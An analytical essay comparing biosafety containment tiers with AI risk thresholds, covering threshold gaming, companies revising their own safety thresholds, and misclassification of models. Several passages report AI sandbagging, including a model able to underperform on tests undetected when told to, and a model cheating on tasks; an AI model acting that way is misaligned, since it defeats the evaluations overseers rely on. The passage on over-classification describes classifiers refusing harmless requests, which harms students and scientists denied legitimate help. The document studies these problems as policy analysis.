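The same kind of mistake caused an outbreak in Beijing in 2004. Researchers at the Chinese National Institute of Virology worked outside high containment with SARS virus they thought was inactivated. Blacksell and colleagues count 11 cases and 747 people exposed.

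A test for survivors can miss them simply because it examines a sample. Suppose that 20 live spores remain in a batch, scattered at random, and staff test 5% of it with a method that detects any live spore. The probability that the sample contains none is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

so the batch passes more than a third of the time. Testing 10% reduces this to about 12%. If the treatment works better and leaves only five live spores, a 5% sample misses them all 77% of the time. A nearly successful treatment is therefore especially likely to produce a false all-clear, although fewer survivors also mean less danger.

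It makes more sense to demand strong evidence before anyone moves material down a tier than to treat all anthrax as live. A blanket rule would have prevented the CDC and Dugway incidents, but laboratories want dead anthrax so that they can work with it outside high containment, for example to develop detectors. The sixth edition of the American manual includes a new appendix on inactivation and verification.

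Tiers also cannot protect people from material that nobody has recorded. In July 2014, staff moving laboratories on the NIH campus in Maryland found old vials of variola virus, which causes smallpox, in cold storage. The virus belonged in one of the most secure laboratories in the world, but nobody knew it was there.

### American rules for dangerous experiments

An experiment can also change which risk group a microbe belongs in. Biosafety levels handle this poorly because the laboratory has to choose its precautions before it knows the result. NIH has had guidelines since 1976 for research on recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have combined in the laboratory. Under these guidelines, a few experiments need the NIH director's approval, while for the least worrying the researcher only has to notify a local committee when work begins. The guidelines are compulsory for any institution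 that receives NIH money for such research.

In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy for federally funded research, which divides the work it covers into two categories. Category 1 is work on listed microbes and toxins if the work could be expected to produce one of nine worrying outcomes, such as greater resistance to treatment, and someone could misuse the results. Category 2 is work expected to create or enhance a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Category 1 research needs approval from the institution and the funding agency, and category 2 also needs review by the responsible government department.

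The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, requiring officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, and paused such research elsewhere until the new policy was ready. Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. The order defines the dangerous kind by its potential for significant consequences for society and by seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility.

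NIH asked researchers to identify affected projects and suspended dozens of them by July 2025. The 120-day deadline passed in early September without a replacement policy.

The 2024 policy was tiered, with more review for the category that could start a pandemic. The pause is closer to uniform protection, because it stops everything within the definition, however well a laboratory manages its risks. This avoids relying on individual reviews that might be too lenient. But much then depends on the definition, which could stop a useful vaccine study as well as a reckless experiment. Both approaches also depend on predicting what an experiment will produce. CDC's chapter on risk assessment notes that several researchers had engineered microbes that turned out to be unexpectedly more virulent.

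### How far the comparison with AI goes

The strongest similarity between biosafety and AI safety is that classifying a virus or a model doesn't settle which precautions it needs. A virus in one risk group can require different measures for different procedures, and an AI model can require different safeguards for use inside a company than for public release. Anthropic drew the same distinction when it revised its AI Safety Levels in 2024.

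The inactivation accidents could have a parallel in AI. A company may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then treat it as safe for wide release. A short test may miss problems that appear later, as the check on the anthrax at CDC did, and the people who receive the model will be less careful if they believe the danger is gone. Biosafety experience therefore supports asking developers for better evidence when they want to relax precautions than when they want to tighten them.

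The comparison is weaker on classification. Scientists can place *Salmonella* in a risk group because doctors have treated it for generations and its main properties are well known. A new AI model has no such history, and each major version may have abilities that earlier ones lacked and that tests before release miss. An engineered microbe is a closer parallel. The American research policies are also closer than biosafety levels, since they also require classifying something before anyone knows exactly what it will be. The rule that keeps relatives of BSL-4 microbes at BSL-4 until there are data would be demanding for AI. Applied literally, it would require top-tier safeguards for every successor of a top-tier model until its developer had shown that they were unnecessary.

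Biosafety levels are also designed to keep microbes inside a laboratory, whereas AI companies build models for people to use. Airlocks and sealed rooms are a reasonable analogy for protecting model weights from theft or testing a dangerous system internally, but they offer little guidance on a product with millions of users, some of whom will try to defeat its safeguards.

Mistakes are harder to correct once a model has been copied. Microbes multiply too, but a laboratory that finds live anthrax in a BSL-2 room can move it back to BSL-3 or destroy it, and health workers can trace and isolate people after an escape, as they did in Beijing. A developer that publishes a model's weights and later discovers that the model belonged in a higher tier can strengthen the safeguards only on its own copy.

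## Threshold gaming

Threshold gaming means changing a system, its measurement or the threshold to stay in a lower tier. The developer of Larch, the invented language model from earlier, could train it with slightly less compute to keep it below a threshold. The developer could also test the model half-heartedly, so that a dangerous ability doesn't show up in the results. A company that writes its own rules can instead move the threshold.

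A developer that makes a model less dangerous to avoid stricter duties has done what the rule-maker hoped for. Avoidance becomes gaming when the developer lowers the proxy that determines the model's tier without reducing the risk.

### Why a line attracts gaming

Most thresholds add duties all at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crossing a compute threshold costs a developer $2 million in testing and security, and that each 1% cut in training compute makes the model slightly worse and loses $200,000 in sales. A developer planning to train 4% above the threshold can cut its compute, lose $800,000 in sales and save $2 million. One that is 30% above would lose $6 million to save $2 million, so it accepts the duties. Any developer less than 10% above the threshold gains by dropping below it. In general, the width of this range in percent is the cost of the added duties divided by the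 cost of each 1% cut.

Threshold gaming produces bunching, an unusually large number of products or firms just under the threshold. To measure it, economists count the products or firms at each distance from the threshold, fit a smooth curve to the counts further away, and compare the curve with the counts close by. If the curve predicts 40 models just under the threshold and there are 70, about 30 probably moved there. Bunching shows that people responded to the rule, but not whether they changed the product or only the figures they reported.

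### Heavier cars and smaller firms

Japan's fuel-economy rules set targets that fell in steps as a car's weight rose. If a 1,190 kg car had to travel 17 km per litre and a 1,200 kg car only 16 km (invented figures), a carmaker could comply by adding 10 kg instead of improving the engine. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) looked for bunching in car weights at the real steps and found large distortions. A summary of the study in *Working Papers*, from the research group E2e, explains that carmakers had a strong incentive to add weight, but only up to the points where the target dropped.

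In a draft of the study, Ito and Sallee report that 10% of vehicles bunched at the steps. They estimate that the extra weight did $1,500 of harm to other people per altered car, or $700 million a year across the Japanese market. Heavier cars endanger others more in a crash and burn more fuel, so the gaming worked against the purpose of the rule.

The study also covers a later incentive for cars that beat their target. A car qualified if its combination of weight and fuel economy put it above a staircase-shaped line, so a carmaker could reach the line by improving fuel economy, adding weight or doing both. Ito and Sallee compared cars sold in 2008, before this incentive, with those sold in 2012, and used redesigns of existing models to estimate benefits as well as costs. A single target for every car would have removed the reason to add weight, but makers of large cars would have found it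 much harder to meet.

In France, many labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and share profits. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) combined data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 with a model in which better managers run larger firms. Productive firms that would otherwise have grown past 50 employees stay just below the threshold, and the researchers used this distortion in firm sizes to estimate that the laws cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

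The cost to the economy depends heavily on how freely wages can adjust. An earlier version of the study, using data from 2002 to 2007, estimated the loss at below 1% of GDP if wages adjust freely and above 5% if they can't fall. In both cases workers lose most, while small firms gain because the laws burden their larger competitors. Small AI developers may likewise gain from a threshold above them, even if they never change anything to stay below it.

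The car study better shows how gaming can increase a danger, because carmakers made their products worse in the respect the rule addressed. The French study is more about growth that never happened. An AI developer that stays below a compute threshold by training a smaller model resembles the French firms, and the public may even be safer for it. A developer that gets the same dangerous abilities in a way the compute proxy misses is a bigger worry.

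### Chips built to fit an export limit

The clearest example close to AI is in hardware. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI models, met both thresholds. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a transfer rate of 400. It later sold a version of its more powerful H100 as the H800, with the transfer rate cut from 900 to 400.

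Nvidia did this openly and within the rules. The slower connection also reduced risk somewhat, since training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. But the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, a leading open-weight model of late 2024, on about 2,000 H800s. Connection speed, the rule's proxy for risk, had fallen by more than half, but the chips' usefulness for training had fallen much less.

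A year after the first rule, the government dropped the transfer rate from the test and set limits on total processing performance and performance density (processing power relative to chip area). The density limit makes it harder to divide one restricted chip into several small unrestricted ones. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a processing score of about 2,368, just under one of the new thresholds, 2,400. Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit, she would control its export the next day. The government required licences for the H20 in April 2025 but reversed its position on sales within months.

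Each correction came after Chinese customers had had time to buy the redesigned chips. A regulator that has to rewrite a rule for every new product will usually act too late, especially when the product lasts for years.

### Staying under a compute threshold

AI developers have at least three ways to keep a capable model below a compute threshold. They can split the training between companies, train a small model on the answers of a large one, or postpone some of the training until after the model has been classified.

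Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company continues training it with another 5 × 10^25. The total is above California's threshold of 10^26, but neither company used that much alone. SB 53 requires the second company to add the operations used in the original training to its own. This should close the loophole if the second company knows the first company's figure, but a company that buys or downloads a model may not know it.

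Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This spares the many businesses that adjust a model slightly for their own customers. But the allowance grows with the model's training compute. For Larch, trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, it is about 1.3 × 10^25, which exceeds the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If three unrelated companies in turn each added 1.2 × 10^25 operations to Larch, the total would nearly double to 7.6 × 10^25, and none of them would exceed the one-third limit. Larch's developer would still have duties for the original model, but it might know little about the final one.

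The other route is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. The Commission's guidelines partly account for this by counting compute spent on generating synthetic training data. In California, a developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a teacher is a frontier developer whatever it does with the student, but an unrelated company that buys access to the teacher and trains a student on its answers is not.

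In principle, capability thresholds handle distillation better. OpenAI tests a distilled model if its capabilities have increased unexpectedly, however little compute it took. But if the original model was below the High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily assumes that a distilled or fine-tuned version needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. Someone therefore has to notice the increase before the full tests begin.

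SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold is harder to avoid. The law counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a large company can't get under it by training its models in a small subsidiary. A start-up that a large company funds but doesn't control could still qualify as below the threshold. Few developers would turn away customers to stay under it, because the extra duties cost little compared with the lost revenue.

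New York's legislature set different thresholds in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also explicitly covered models distilled from these if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53, including one that would replace the compute-cost test with a $500 million revenue threshold.

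These ways of avoiding compute thresholds are inferred from the wording of the rules, not from cases in which a regulator caught a developer using them. Evidence of their use would be hard to get. The rules are new (the European duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026), developers count their own operations, and there are too few large models for a bunching study like the one on Japanese cars. A low count is also weak evidence that a developer meant to avoid a threshold. DeepSeek's published figures imply that V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold, but good engineering and a shortage of chips are enough to explain that.

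### Weak tests and models that hold back

Changing the measurement can be much easier than changing the model. A capability test shows only what testers managed to get the model to do, and the developer usually decides how hard the testers try. Fewer attempts at each task, poorer tools or a less experienced team will all lower the score.

Anthropic has published an example of weak testing effort, though not of proven gaming. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Tests in one area had not been designed to show whether the model was a safe distance from the threshold. Anthropic judged that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model, and began to track such gaps. Outsiders may be unable to tell an honest mistake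 from a self-serving one, which is a good reason to set standards for testing effort before anyone sees a score.

Anthropic changed its standard of proof that same month. It stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or set off alarms too early. Developers can't train a model to score just below a fixed cutoff if there isn't one, but they have more room to argue that the model is far enough from the threshold.

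The model itself may also underperform in tests. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and defines it as a tendency to behave significantly differently in tests than under real conditions. The model might do this because its training rewarded it, or because it recognises a test and has aims of its own. OpenAI plans to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or else to classify the model by a cautious upper estimate of its ability. For instance, if a model scored 55% and testers thought it could have scored up to 20 points higher, OpenAI would treat it as a 75% model.

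Outside testers have begun to check whether models strategically underperform on evaluations. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be doing this. The review also caught many cases of the model cheating on tasks. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model, which made METR more confident in the results. These checks depend on the model's written reasoning being a reasonably accurate account of what it is doing, and on the developer's answers being true.

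Outsiders can also examine the argument built on the measurements. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that covers catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model. METR then published an updated review that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes to the report.

### When companies move the line

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The earlier version left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff working for a capable foreign state. The new version left out all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time.

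Anthropic argued that the chemical and biological danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. It added that few employees could have stolen the model anyway. For automated research, it said the danger was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights. These arguments about the safeguard's purpose are reasonable, but they would have been just as reasonable a year earlier. Because Anthropic made them eight days before the requirement applied, it can't expect outsiders to take them entirely on trust.

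Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research more than once in 2026 after finding it hard to apply. In February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but admitted that reaching that conclusion required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, which is roughly what crossing the threshold would have required.

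| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Set a new line at AI progress that fits two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Replaced the earlier threshold |
| 2 April | Specified that overall progress must double, not researchers' productivity | Ruled out an easier reading |
| 8 July | Excluded cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing | Made the line harder to reach |
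| 10 November | Stated that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress | Crossed the line |

Doubling the rate of progress is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3 times as much compute and 3 times better algorithms, or 9 times in all. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times. If AI doubled researchers' productivity and this raised the improvement in algorithms from 3 to 5 times (an invented figure), the total would be only 15 times. April's clarification therefore made a large difference to anyone who had understood the threshold the other way.

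July's change excluded a different case, in which AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold a year to threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. Without them, ninefold progress would have taken two years, so AI has doubled the rate. The July version doesn't count this, because it also requires progress to be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period Anthropic observed before AI contributed much. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend might just continue.

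The July version took effect one week before the date covered by Anthropic's August Risk Report, which put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, which had access to a private version of the report, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

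The result also affected oversight. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model beyond this threshold. While the company remained below the threshold, a review was required only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for one. METR carried out its review anyway, but Anthropic could have chosen not to have one.

OpenAI's exception for competitors' releases also lets it lower its requirements without changing the model or the tests. OpenAI argues that when a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the risk to the world rises and OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve less. It can adjust its requirements only in the capability area concerned, and must share information to show that its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. That is easy to show if the competitor has almost no safeguards, so most of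 the protection comes from OpenAI's promise not to meaningfully increase overall risk, which OpenAI assesses. Anthropic has a clause that works in the opposite direction. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

### Correction or evasion

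Companies need to be able to correct a bad threshold. When Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy, nobody had run one before, and some of the early thresholds were poor guesses. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as a threshold and made it a checkpoint for more testing, because it no longer thought that ability alone justified ASL-3. The same update added a threshold for AI research, which a company that only wanted fewer duties would have had little reason to do.

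In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts that a rule nobody can ever relax will never be strict to begin with. But he expects AI companies to change or find a way to ignore a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would set a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event, and have companies make real sacrifices even when they have come to think the rule is foolish. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that Anthropic's February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

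A workable test, based on his point about pending events, is whether the company would have made the same change if no model had been near the threshold. The May 2025 amendment is fairly well reasoned, but its timing counts against it. The revisions of the research threshold are harder to judge. They match Anthropic's stated purpose, but the April and July revisions both made the threshold harder to reach while Anthropic's models were approaching it.

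In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models, although it did not think its newest released model had crossed it. It could easily have waited, which is evidence against the view that it was simply evading the threshold. But the declaration committed Anthropic to less than it would have a year earlier, because the February rewrite had turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, only the statement in a filing for its stock market listing.

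### Making gaming harder

Developers have much less incentive to stay just below a threshold if duties increase gradually above it. In the example at the start of this section, the $2 million in duties began all at once. If they grew evenly until a developer was 40% above the line, each 1% of extra compute would add $50,000 in duties and still bring in $200,000 in sales, so cutting back would no longer pay. Gradual duties can still influence decisions a little, because the last bit of compute is often worth so little to the developer that even a small duty may outweigh it. Some duties are also hard to phase in. A developer can test more often or admit more auditors as its models grow, but a partial safety case is of little use.

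A common floor has a similar effect. If every developer already had to take half of the $2 million in precautions, crossing the line would cost only $1 million more, and cutting back would save money only for developers up to 5% above the line, instead of 10%. Uniform protection leaves no line between tiers to game, although developers may still try to get outside the scope of the rule.

Using several proxies helps only if they are combined well. The 2022 chip rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by bringing a chip below one of them. SB 53's heaviest duties have the same weakness in principle, because a developer can avoid them by staying below either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold. A rule triggered by exceeding any one limit is much harder to avoid, but it covers more harmless systems. The EU AI Act comes close to this approach, since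 the Commission can place a model in the stricter class even if it falls below the compute threshold.

Anti-avoidance clauses, such as SB 53's counting of affiliates and New York's original provision on distillation, target particular tricks. A broader clause could require regulators to disregard any arrangement whose main purpose is to stay below a threshold. It would cover tricks nobody has thought of yet, but regulators would have to prove that purpose, and honest developers would be less sure how the rules applied to them. Broad clauses are probably most useful against splitting work between companies, since contracts and emails may show why the companies split it.

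None of this restrains a company that can change its own threshold. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's policy after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes a log of changes with reasons, which is how outsiders know about most of the revisions described above. A stronger rule would delay any relaxation for several months, or keep the old threshold for models already in training, so that a company could correct a threshold but couldn't benefit immediately. Legislators could also take away companies' power to set the threshold.

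In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, along with evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-like access. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. Access alone won't let the public check a threshold decision, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

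## Misclassification

A developer can follow every rule honestly and its system can still end up in the wrong tier. Under-classification leaves a dangerous system without the safeguards it needs, while over-classification burdens developers and users without making anyone safer. These errors happen when the measure used to assign tiers is a poor proxy for risk, when people interpret a definition differently, when test results are inconclusive, or when the risk changes after the tier is assigned.

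### How well compute tracks capability

When EU lawmakers settled on a threshold of 10^25 operations in 2023, very few models exceeded it. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 that did. That year, Kumar and Manning forecast that there would be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The AI Act's upper class is for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but a class of a hundred models will include many less advanced ones.

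The threshold also misses capable models, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that pace has continued, a developer in December 2026 needs about 2 × 10^23 operations to match a model that took 10^25 in March 2023. Even at the slow end of the range, the developer would need about 10^24 operations.

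The 10^25 threshold is now too low if the upper tier is meant to pick out the most advanced models of the day, but too high if it is meant to include every model above a fixed level of danger. In the second case, the error grows each year.

Reasoning models further weaken the link between training compute and capability. DeepSeek made its R1 model, released in January 2025, by training V3 further, using about 5% as many chip-hours as the original run. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 solved 80% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 39% for V3, and roughly equalled OpenAI's o1. Yet its total training compute was only about a third of the European threshold.

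Models like R1 work through a problem at length before answering, so their ability also depends on how much compute the user allows. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model completed 55% of a set of command-line tasks at low effort and 65% at maximum effort. Its training compute was the same in both cases.

Kumar and Manning also examined a moving threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expected it to capture only 14 to 16 models a year. But a developer could not be sure of its tier without knowing what competitors were training, and a dangerous model would drop out of the class once much larger models had been trained. A fixed compute threshold is still an easy way to choose models for testing, but it is a much weaker basis for presuming how dangerous a model is.

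### How people read the EU's use categories

People can agree more easily on how much compute an AI system used than on whether it is high-risk. In early 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, assessed 106 company AI systems under the draft AI Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15%. Most of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety.

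Hauer and colleagues (2023) had computer scientists and lawyers classify projects from a German database under the Commission's original proposal. They found that about 30% would face regulation, and that it was often unclear whether a given provision applied. Neither study used a representative sample of AI systems, and both predate the final exemption in Article 6(3). That exemption settles some doubtful cases but creates others, such as the chatbot that summarises loan applications.

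Each study reports one classification per system, so neither shows how often separate companies would classify the same product differently. The Commission could measure this before the duties begin in December 2027 by asking several companies and national authorities to classify the same 50 product descriptions separately. The descriptions they disagreed on most would show which definitions the guidelines need to clarify.

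### The "zone of ambiguity" in biology

Capability is a closer measure of danger than compute or intended use, but tests of it can be inconclusive. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing does not prove that the risk is high either, because a model that answers virology questions well may still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory.

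Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial and calls the results ambiguous. It does not name the trial, but it probably means the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, since they thank Anthropic staff for their help. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

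The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They used a harmless virus in tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was the share who completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Share completing the three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
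| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. AI may have helped a little on other measures. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

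The participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. For instance, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for advice, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The benefit was much larger on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also outperformed experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. A regulator who saw only Zhang's study would probably choose a higher tier than one who saw only the laboratory trial.

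Forecasts of biological risk nevertheless converged once forecasters had seen the trial's results and each other's estimates, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. But those results are for models from mid-2025. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's researchers, reports that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

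The METR post therefore proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the quick tests that companies run on each model. This means accepting some risk between trials. That is reasonable only if the company can tighten safeguards later, which it cannot do once it has published the model's weights.

Smaller trials are faster but easier to misread. In one Anthropic trial, people using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote virology protocols that scored 0.52 on average, compared with 0.61 for people using its predecessor. The newer model may have been less helpful, but its users also had three days for the task instead of four. Opus 4.6 was also the first Anthropic model to pass the lower thresholds on all six tasks in a computational biology set. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the next weapons threshold, but said the conclusion was less clear than it would like.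 The group MCNAIR makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's later finding about Claude Mythos 5.1, a finding that depended heavily on the judgement of experts, possibly fewer than ten.

### Ruling out automated AI research

Opus 4.6 was also hard to classify on AI research. To meet Anthropic's threshold in force in February 2026, a model had to be able to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests that Anthropic had used to rule out this ability. In one test, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold improvement. The model used an experimental set of tools for that result, and achieved a 190-fold improvement with the standard tools.

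Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Eleven thought Opus 4.6 was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher in their area, even after three months of better tools. Three thought it likely, and two thought it already could. Several of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, so Anthropic contacted all five. It found that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or that they became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final count as zero out of 16.

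Anthropic describes no similar follow-up with the eleven who said no. Rechecking only the answers that point to the higher tier can only move the result downwards, though the corrections may all have been right. METR reviewed the same survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report and considered it weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at estimating such things. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research.

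In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees that ASL-3 was the right level for the model but thinks the system for deciding this "has broken down". He adds that every other company's system is worse.

Anthropic's newer threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, still leaves classification difficult. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also had to judge how much of the speedup came from AI, and thought most of it probably did. Because the plausible range extends both below and above two, the estimate cannot show whether a company has crossed the threshold.

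### How OpenAI settled Astra's level

OpenAI resolved its doubts about Astra much faster. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and 25 days later it concluded that the model had reached that level.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and while taking it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

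Experts then tried the model on well-protected real software. OpenAI reports that Astra built a complete browser attack that let it run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This evidence was more conclusive than the biology trial because an attack on software either works or fails, and testers can find out quickly without recruiting anyone. The Critical threshold also concerns what the model can do alone, whereas the biology trial measured how much it helped beginners. Applying the threshold still required some judgement, since OpenAI's definition refers to "many" well-protected critical systems and the expert examples it published cover a browser and an operating system, but a few more examples would probably have made little practical difference.

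OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after deciding that its safeguards were sufficient. That decision was separate from the model's classification, for which the evidence was easier to check. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when testers told it to, but had no evidence that the model did this on its own. If a later model did, testers might place it in too low a risk tier while believing their results were clear.

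### Risks that change after classification

A correct classification can become wrong. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, saying that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A developer that assessed risk only before release would have kept the old rating.

New tools can also change a model's risk. Opus 4.6 more than doubled its score on the coding task when Anthropic gave it different tools, and outside developers may take months to build tools that bring out what a model can do. The risk also depends on who uses the model. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports what may have been real attempts at misuse, whereas most earlier examples came from research settings. Such reports are a good reason to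 revisit a model's tier even if its test scores haven't changed.

A tier can also become too strict when circumstances change. For example, software makers may fix the flaws that a cyber model could exploit, or better laboratory screening may stop a would-be attacker from buying DNA. Developers therefore need a way to lower a classification as well as raise it, but lowering it should require strong evidence.

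### What over-classification costs

Suppose users send a model 10 million biology questions and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A classifier blocks 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others (all figures are invented). It stops 950 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Blocking that many harmless requests may be justified if the model could help someone make a weapon, but it has no safety benefit if the model is too weak to help.

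Many of the people refused would be students and scientists. The same problem arises in cybersecurity, where people must find a flaw before they can exploit or fix it. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it intended in the long term and might interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity. If attackers have a comparable model from elsewhere, other defenders are at a disadvantage for as long as only a few testers can use Astra's most advanced abilities.

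Over-classification can also slow development. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's training and release in August, and held back a large training run for future versions until the 28th. These delays were justified for a model that turned out to be Critical. A company that did the same for a series of harmless models would lose time and money, and its staff might start to treat the precautions as a formality.

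### Placing doubtful cases in the higher tier

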